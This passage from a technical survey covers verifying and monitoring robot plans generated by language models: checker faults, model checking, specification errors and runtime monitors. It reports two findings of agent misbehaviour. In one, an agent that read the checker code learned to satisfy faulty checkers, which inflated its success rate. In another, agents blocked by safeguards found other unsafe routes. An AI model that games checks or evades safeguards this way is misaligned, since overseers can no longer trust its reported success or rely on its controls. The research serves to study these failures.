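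Hiding the success criteria can also affect what an agent learns. Li and colleagues describe an experiment on 16 RoboDojo tasks whose checkers disagreed with their instructions. One agent could read the checkers' code while it built up a library of skills, and another saw only whether each run had passed. Under the original checkers, the first agent's library succeeded in 51.6% of test runs and the second's in 27.8%. When the researchers judged the same runs by criteria that followed the instructions, the success rates were 45.0% and 47.2%. The first agent's apparent advantage came from learning to satisfy the faulty checkers. Testing on hidden starting situations alone would not have revealed this, because a faulty checker makes the same mistake in new situations.

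A second checker helps most if it has better evidence. On FailBench, a majority vote of the three best models scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best one alone. Cropping the images to the part that decides the outcome raised the best model's score from 0.773 to 0.797, correcting 223 verdicts but making 160 correct ones wrong. In another of Guan and colleagues' experiments, the judge chose which runs the controller learned from, and the controller's final success rate was 75.6% in the worst setting. Asking the judge again with a picture from a second camera raised this to 94.0%. Making the judge stricter was less reliable. In one setting, the stricter judge rejected so many good runs that final success fell from 91.4% to 72.8%.

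An agent can also gather more evidence itself. Li and colleagues report on Fly-by-Code, a system for simulated drones with arms. When the agent can't tell whether an attempt worked, it writes small programs to move the camera or touch an object. False claims of completion fell from 25 to 5 in 60 trials.

Luo and colleagues propose a way to test learned judges before any training. The developer runs the initial policy a few hundred times, labels the failures, and checks whether the judge scores any kind of failure higher than the runs it could replace. The test correctly predicted whether wrong-object failures would increase in all nine of their studies, including seven where they made the prediction before training. They also found a repair that works in simulation. Before the judge scores a run, the simulator returns every object the instruction does not mention to its starting position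 and renders the images again, so opening the wrong drawer earns no credit. With this change, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, about the same as with the simulator's own measure.

Testers can also give a checker runs or programs that it ought to reject. *RoboBugBench* (2026), a benchmark for repairing robot software, includes fake repairs for this purpose. Because its behavioural test accepted some of them, it describes its repair rates as bounds, not as counts of correct repairs. Song and colleagues kept the situations that had exposed the 61 defects as a permanent test set for their repaired checkers, and confirmed that these checkers still accepted 1,233 expert runs.

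The counterexample with the second pedestrian already provides such a test for the driving robot. The tester stages it once with the faulty plan before the real tests. If the checker reports no violation, as it would with the call log, its verdicts on other runs of that plan are not evidence that the plan follows the pedestrian rule.

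## Checking every run of a model

Testing and directed search examine one run at a time, whereas a model checker examines every run of a finite model of the plan and its surroundings. Yang and colleagues used a model checker to find the second pedestrian and the missing backpack.

As before, T is the set of all traces the plan can produce, and S is the set of traces that satisfy the specification. Let M be the set of traces of the model. A successful check proves M ⊆ S. To conclude that the plan satisfies its specification, T ⊆ S, the tester also needs T ⊆ M, which means the model includes every trace the plan can produce. Testers who rely on runs have the opposite problem, because they observe only part of T.

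### From a plan to an automaton

Yang and colleagues first parse the plan into an abstract syntax tree, which shows the structure of the code. For example, the statements inside an `if` are branches below it. An algorithm with a fixed rule for each keyword then converts the tree into a finite automaton, a diagram of states and arrows. Each function call becomes a state labelled with its proposition, and each arrow is labelled with the condition under which the plan follows it. The automaton leaves out variable assignments that are irrelevant to the rule being checked.

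For the last three lines of the faulty right-turn plan, four states are enough: *check*, *stop*, *velocity* and *end*.

- From *check*, the plan goes to *stop* if a pedestrian is in view and to *velocity* otherwise.
- From *stop*, it always goes to *velocity*.
- From *velocity*, it always goes to *end* and stays there.

A separate diagram, called a transition system, represents the surroundings. It has one state for each combination of observations, with arrows from every state to every state, including itself. The driving robot has only one observation, so this diagram has two states, *pedestrian* and *clear*, and four arrows, which allow every possible sequence of the two states without anyone having to describe how pedestrians behave.

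### The product of plan and world

The model checker works on the product of the two diagrams. Each state of the product pairs a state of the plan with a state of the world. At every step, the plan follows the arrow that fits the current world state, and the world can move to either of its states.

| Plan | World | Propositions that hold | Plan's next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| check | pedestrian | pedestrian | stop |
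| check | clear | none | velocity |
| stop | pedestrian | pedestrian, stop | velocity |
| stop | clear | stop | velocity |
| velocity | pedestrian | pedestrian, velocity | end |
| velocity | clear | velocity | end |
| end | pedestrian | pedestrian | end |
| end | clear | none | end |

This gives eight combined states and 16 arrows, since the world has two options at each step. The rule G(pedestrian → X ¬velocity) forbids any arrow from a state with *pedestrian* to a state with *velocity*. There are two such arrows, both from the state where the plan is at *stop* and a pedestrian is in view. The plan can reach that state in one step from the start, so the rule fails. The path through *check*, *stop* and *velocity*, with a pedestrian in view throughout, is the counterexample shown earlier.

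The second pedestrian is an interpretation of this path, because the model has only one proposition for pedestrians and cannot distinguish a second person from the first one still crossing. The model also contains no probabilities, so the counterexample shows that a violation is possible but not how often it happens.

### Why a finite search covers infinitely many runs

The compliant right-turn plan loops forever between *check* and either *stop* or *velocity*. Its product has six states and 12 arrows. The plan has infinitely many runs, each infinitely long, but they all follow these arrows. The plan enters *velocity* only from *check* with the way clear, so no arrow leads from *pedestrian* to *velocity*, and no run can break the rule.

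Testing `drive_forward(5)` exhaustively took 1,024 traces, and `drive_forward(6)` would need a new set. An automaton that ignores the loop counter and lets the loop end after any round covers `drive_forward(n)` for every n at once.

The pedestrian rule is easy to check because it compares only neighbouring steps. For a safety rule that depends on steps further back, the model checker adds a third component that records the relevant history. It then looks for a reachable state in which the rule has been broken. There are finitely many combined states, and the search has to visit each only once.

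Model checking can also decide liveness properties, which no finite recording can. If a finite model has an infinite run that violates such a property, it has one that ends by repeating a loop, so the search looks for loops. The compliant plan has one that violates G(pedestrian → F stop):

| Step | Plan | World |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | check | clear |
| 1 | velocity | pedestrian |
| 2 | check | clear |
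| 3 | velocity | pedestrian |

If this continues forever, a pedestrian is in view whenever the robot publishes a velocity but gone whenever it checks for pedestrians. So the robot never stops, and the formula is false.

### Impossible runs and missing runs

The model lets the world change in any way at any step, so it includes a run in which pedestrians disappear every time the robot looks, which doesn't happen on any real street. This makes the model an over-approximation, meaning that it contains every real run along with some impossible ones. If a plan passes in such a model, it also passes on every real run, but if it fails, somebody has to judge whether the counterexample could happen.

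The tester can remove impossible runs by narrowing the world model. If the model assumes that every pedestrian stays in view for at least two steps, anyone who appears while the robot is publishing a velocity is still in view at the next check. The robot then stops, and the compliant plan satisfies the formula.

Narrowing a model can also remove real violations. A tester might reason that `stop` holds the robot until the pedestrian has gone, and delete the arrow from *pedestrian* to itself. If a pedestrian is in view at *check*, the way is then always clear when the plan reaches *stop*, so both forbidden arrows become unreachable and the faulty plan passes. Deleting the arrow has the same effect as using a simulator that never includes a second pedestrian.

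*Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* recommends including only the transitions that the real system supports, and mentions including all transitions as a more conservative but more demanding option. Its example is a traffic light that changes from red to green to yellow and back to red, but it lists the transitions backwards, as green to red, red to yellow and yellow to green. In a model built from that list, green never changes to yellow, so a plan that breaks a rule only during that change would pass. This mistake is easy to make, but it is in an illustration and may not have affected the experiments.

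Even the full set of transitions covers only the propositions that someone has listed. The delivery robot's model includes only *person* and *backpack*, not the basket or the lounge door.

The result also depends on what counts as one step. `bring_backpack_2` satisfies the backpack rule only if its checks and the question count as a single step. The paper's definition of the product allows the world to change between them, so the implementation presumably treats them as simultaneous.

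### Actions, observations and code

*Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* acknowledges an implicit assumption that every action succeeds. If the robot slides on wet leaves after calling `stop()`, the model has no corresponding run. A tester can relax the assumption by giving an action several outcomes, such as "arrived" and "blocked" for `go_to`, but this makes the model larger.

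The method also assumes that observations are true, because the proposition *pedestrian* stands for both a person in the road and the answer from `pedestrian_observed`. The 2023 paper tries to justify applying its results to real cars by testing an object detector, Grounded SAM, on images from the CARLA simulator and on real driving photographs. The detector was about equally accurate on both at each confidence level. The paper concludes that the controllers keep the same degree of formal guarantee on the road.

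This doesn't follow, because a detector can be equally accurate in both settings and still make errors. If it misses one pedestrian in 20 in each, the robot may drive at the people it misses in either. Modelling such errors would require separate propositions for "pedestrian present" and "pedestrian reported". If the two could differ freely, no plan that ever publishes a velocity would satisfy a rule about pedestrians who are present. The tester would need a measured error rate, and the result would again be a probability.

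Finally, the automaton has to match the code. Yang and colleagues require the model's traces to include every sequence of calls the plan can make, but they don't prove that their algorithm ensures this. The algorithm cannot handle code structures it has no rule for. Their printed pseudocode also seems to contain a mistake, since it attaches each new statement to the start of the preceding block instead of its end. Code that followed it literally would connect *check* directly to *velocity*, whether or not a pedestrian was in view, and leave *stop* with nothing after it. The software evidently avoids this mistake, because the reported counterexample goes from stopping to publishing a velocity.

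Some tools avoid this translation. *Safe-ROS* (2025), which presents an architecture for robots in safety-critical work, distinguishes checking an abstract model from checking the program itself. Java Pathfinder checks Java programs directly, using a modified virtual machine to explore all of a program's possible behaviours. A similar tool for Python plans would still need something to supply the values returned by `pedestrian_observed`, so the tester would have to model the world anyway.

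### Joining verified plans

A long task often consists of several short plans in sequence, such as going straight, turning left and going straight again. Checking the whole sequence takes more computation than checking the parts, so Yang and colleagues offer a theorem that makes it unnecessary. It has two conditions:

1. Each of the two plans satisfies the safety property.
2. Take any beginning of a trace that is not a bad prefix, and add the last step of the first plan and the opening step of the second. The result is still not a bad prefix.

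The theorem concludes that the joined plan satisfies the property. This is false for some properties. Suppose an office robot must never enter the server room once it has picked up coffee, written as G(coffee → G ¬server_room). One plan picks up coffee and ends with a step at which no proposition holds. Another begins with such a step and then enters the server room. Each satisfies the rule by itself, because neither does both things. The second condition holds as well, since adding two empty steps to an acceptable beginning cannot break the rule. But the joined plan does break it:

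| Step | Plan | Propositions that hold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | fetching coffee | coffee |
| 1 | fetching coffee | none |
| 2 | visiting the server room | none |
| 3 | visiting the server room | server_room |

The mistake in the proof comes after the join. The proof treats the rest of the run as safe because the plan that produces it satisfies the property by itself. But entering the server room is a violation only because of what the robot did earlier, and the server-room plan was checked from a start with no coffee.

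The result does hold for rules that restrict only single steps and pairs of neighbouring steps. Each plan satisfies the rule, so it contains no forbidden step or pair. Joining the plans adds only the pair at the join, which the second condition covers, so the whole run satisfies the rule. All seven specifications in the paper are of this kind, so the coffee example does not undermine the paper's results for them.

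For these short rules, however, the second condition is stricter than necessary because it applies to every acceptable beginning, including those the plan cannot produce. For example, one step with a pedestrian in view is an acceptable beginning for the pedestrian rule. If a plan's last step publishes a velocity, adding that step to this beginning gives a bad prefix, so the condition fails even for a plan that never drives at anyone. Limiting the condition to beginnings the plan can produce solves this, and the argument about neighbouring steps still works.

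The translation algorithm gives each plan an empty starting state before its first call, which helps with rules like the pedestrian rule. When the faulty driving plan is cut in two before its last line, the second half only publishes a velocity. The empty state gives that half an earlier step at which a pedestrian may be in view, so it fails its own check and nobody would use it in a sequence. The empty state doesn't help with the coffee rule, which applies however long ago the robot picked up the coffee.

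When a rule depends on what happened before a plan started, the tester can check the server-room plan from both possible pasts. The plan passes if the robot has not picked up coffee and fails if it has, so it may run only if the robot picked up no coffee in any earlier plan. *Composing Specifications*, a theoretical paper on interacting systems, makes the general point that a system guarantees a property only on the assumption that its environment behaves in a certain way. For the server-room plan, the environment includes whatever ran before it. Model-based testing, which derives tests from a model of the correct behaviour, has a similar problem. Van Cuyck, van Arragon and Tretmans (2023) note that, under the standard they had been using, components can each correctly pass their tests and still form a faulty system.

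Yang and colleagues revised their paper in November 2025. In the new abstract, they mention no correction and describe the theorem as covering "any arbitrary combination of the verified programs". The coffee example contradicts the theorem in that form. The theorem is also their reason for training a language model only on safe components, which, according to the abstract, halves the training time compared with training on full programs. That saving holds whether or not the theorem does, but somebody still has to check the assembled program against rules that depend on a longer history.

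### Model checking compared with simulated driving

The 2023 paper is one of the few that compare model checking with trace checking. Its main method counts how many of 15 rules each controller satisfies in the model. The CARLA runs described earlier are its alternative when no model is available.

The fine-tuned language model did better under both methods. Under formal verification, the share of rules satisfied rose from 60% to over 90%. The paper concludes that running controllers in this way can substitute for formal verification when no formal model is available.

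This is a reasonable conclusion for fine-tuning. The training data consist of about 3,000 pairs of answers, and the method requires only a judgment of which answer in each pair is better. Twenty runs will almost certainly expose a plan that breaks a rule 30% of the time, which is enough to rank it below a plan that rarely fails. But the faulty right-turn plan breaks a rule in only 0.2% of runs on the quiet street, so it has a 96% chance of passing all 20 runs and tying with the compliant plan.

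The CARLA percentages also combine several controllers. To find out whether traces can replace model checking for a single plan, the researchers would have to count how many of the controllers that failed in the model passed every run in CARLA. They do not report this number.

### The growth of the model

With n yes/no observations, the full world model has 2^n states and 4^n arrows. The ten observations in the 2023 paper give 1,024 states and about a million arrows, which a computer can handle easily. Thirty observations would give about a billion states and 10^18 arrows. Quantities with many values increase the number of states even faster. A battery level from 0 to 100 and a position on a 100-by-100 grid give about a million combinations.

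This growth is called state explosion. Model checkers such as NuSMV, which both papers from the Texas group use, reduce the problem by representing large sets of states as formulas instead of listing them. Another approach, bounded model checking, turns the search for a violation within k steps into a logic problem for a solver. If the solver finds no violation, longer runs may still contain one, unless k reaches a limit like the 20 steps calculated earlier for a plan with ten internal states.

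Splitting a system into parts can help a great deal if the method tracks how the parts interact. *Scaling GR(1) synthesis via a compositional framework for LTL discrete event control* (2025) applies this approach to a related problem, constructing a controller from a temporal-logic goal. Its method solves problems up to 1,000 times larger than a method that builds the whole system at once can handle.

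The pedestrian and backpack models are tiny because they leave out speeds, distances and positions. Including these quantities could make it possible to check stronger requirements, such as keeping two metres away from people, but somebody would have to choose how finely to divide each quantity and show that the divisions hide nothing important.

### Wrong specifications

A proof that a plan satisfies a formula is of little use if the formula is wrong. One of the three driving rules that Yang and colleagues used for fine-tuning reads:

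G(¬(pedestrian ∨ car ∨ ¬stop_sign) → X ¬stop)

The condition is true when there is a stop sign but no pedestrian or car, so the formula forbids the robot to stop at the next step in that situation. Yang and colleagues may have meant that the robot should not stop without a reason, which the formula would express without the ¬ before *stop_sign*. The corresponding rule in the 2023 paper is that the robot must eventually stop if there is a stop sign. The model checker cannot detect such a mistake, and Yang and colleagues report that fine-tuning made the language model more likely to satisfy each of the rules, including this one.

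The people who use a robot may not be able to write formulas. In *As You Wish* (Zuzuárregui and Carpin, 2026), farmers describe missions in ordinary English. One language model writes the mission plan, and another, without seeing the plan, writes a temporal-logic formula for it. A separate program generates example runs that satisfy the formula, and a third model judges whether they match the farmer's request. If they do, the model checker SPIN checks the plan against the formula. Any disagreement leads to another attempt, up to a limit of ten.

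The system succeeded in 63 of 70 trials across 14 missions. The example runs revealed at least one misunderstanding. A request for two carbon dioxide readings "of two trees next to each other" could mean one reading per tree or two.

But one farmer asked the robot to plant a row 300 feet long in a field measuring about 285 by 275 feet. The language models had received the dimensions, and none of them flagged the row's length. A mission that appears to be the same one is listed as successful in all five attempts, with no conflict between plan and formula. The two agreed because both came from the same request and neither mentioned the edge of the field. Example runs would not have helped much, because a run in which the robot plants 300 feet of beans matches the farmer's request.

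The type of formula contributes to the problem. Zuzuárregui and Carpin exclude the operator "always" so that a finite run can show that a mission is complete. Their language can still use "until" to express "the robot stays inside the field until the mission is finished", but someone has to think of including this constraint. Zuzuárregui and Carpin recommend checking such general constraints for every mission, whatever the user asks for.

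### Models written by language models

Yang and colleagues convert plans with a fixed algorithm, so a person can inspect its rules once, and any correction applies to every plan. A language model can translate a wider range of text, but each translation may contain a new mistake.

Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, tested model checking on planning problems from the PlanBench benchmark. GPT-5 received a problem and a proposed plan in English, then wrote a model for the NuSMV model checker and a formula for the goal. NuSMV then checked whether the plan was valid. For comparison, GPT-5 also judged the plans directly.

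| Method | No verdict | Correct verdicts, where there was one | Invalid plans among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 writes a model for NuSMV | 6.87% | 95.89% | 0.56% |
| GPT-5 judges directly | 0% | 99.59% | 0.35% |

Adding the model checker made the results worse. The formal method was right about 89% of the time if a missing verdict counts as an error. NuSMV's reasoning is exact, so the errors must come from what GPT-5 gave it. Ramani and colleagues also found models that passed without fully reflecting the plan's intent, so a verdict can be correct by luck while the proof is about a different plan.

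The experiment used one example in the prompt and low reasoning effort, and stronger models would probably do better. Direct judgement also has a disadvantage that the percentages don't measure, since it leaves nothing to inspect, whereas a person can read, correct and reuse a NuSMV model.

Translation into formal language is a common weakness. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) and called specification the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL, a language for describing planning problems, had the right meaning. SENTINEL found rates of over 70% for safety rules in temporal logic, so the difficulty varies considerably with the task. Dantas and colleagues give most of their main findings the lowest grade of certainty, because each is based on only one or two studies.

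### Monitoring the run that happens

A runtime monitor checks the rules while the robot is working. It does not need a model of every possible run, because it checks only the current one. It can also detect events that a model has ruled out. If the tester has deleted the arrow from *pedestrian* to itself, a monitor can intervene when a pedestrian appears at two consecutive steps. *Programming Safe Robotics Systems* uses monitoring this way in its Drona framework, which tests robot software under assumptions about the surroundings and the low-level controllers, and then checks during operation that those assumptions hold.

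Noticing a problem is useful only if the robot can respond safely. *ULGEN* (Yalcinkaya, Torfah and colleagues, 2023) pairs advanced controllers, designed for performance, with safe controllers, designed to guarantee certain specifications. For a slow robot on a pavement, the safe controller may only have to stop the wheels. Stopping halfway across a busy junction could be worse than driving on, so a robot there needs a different fallback, which somebody also has to verify. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) points out that the strict guarantees for such safeguards depend on a model of how the robot moves.

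Blocking dangerous actions also doesn't ensure that the task gets done. Dantas and colleagues report that monitoring reduced unsafe actions by 65% in one study of household agents. In another study, of software agents that carry out transactions, a safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions. But in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. A fixed robot plan cannot look for another route, but it may be unable to continue after an action is blocked.
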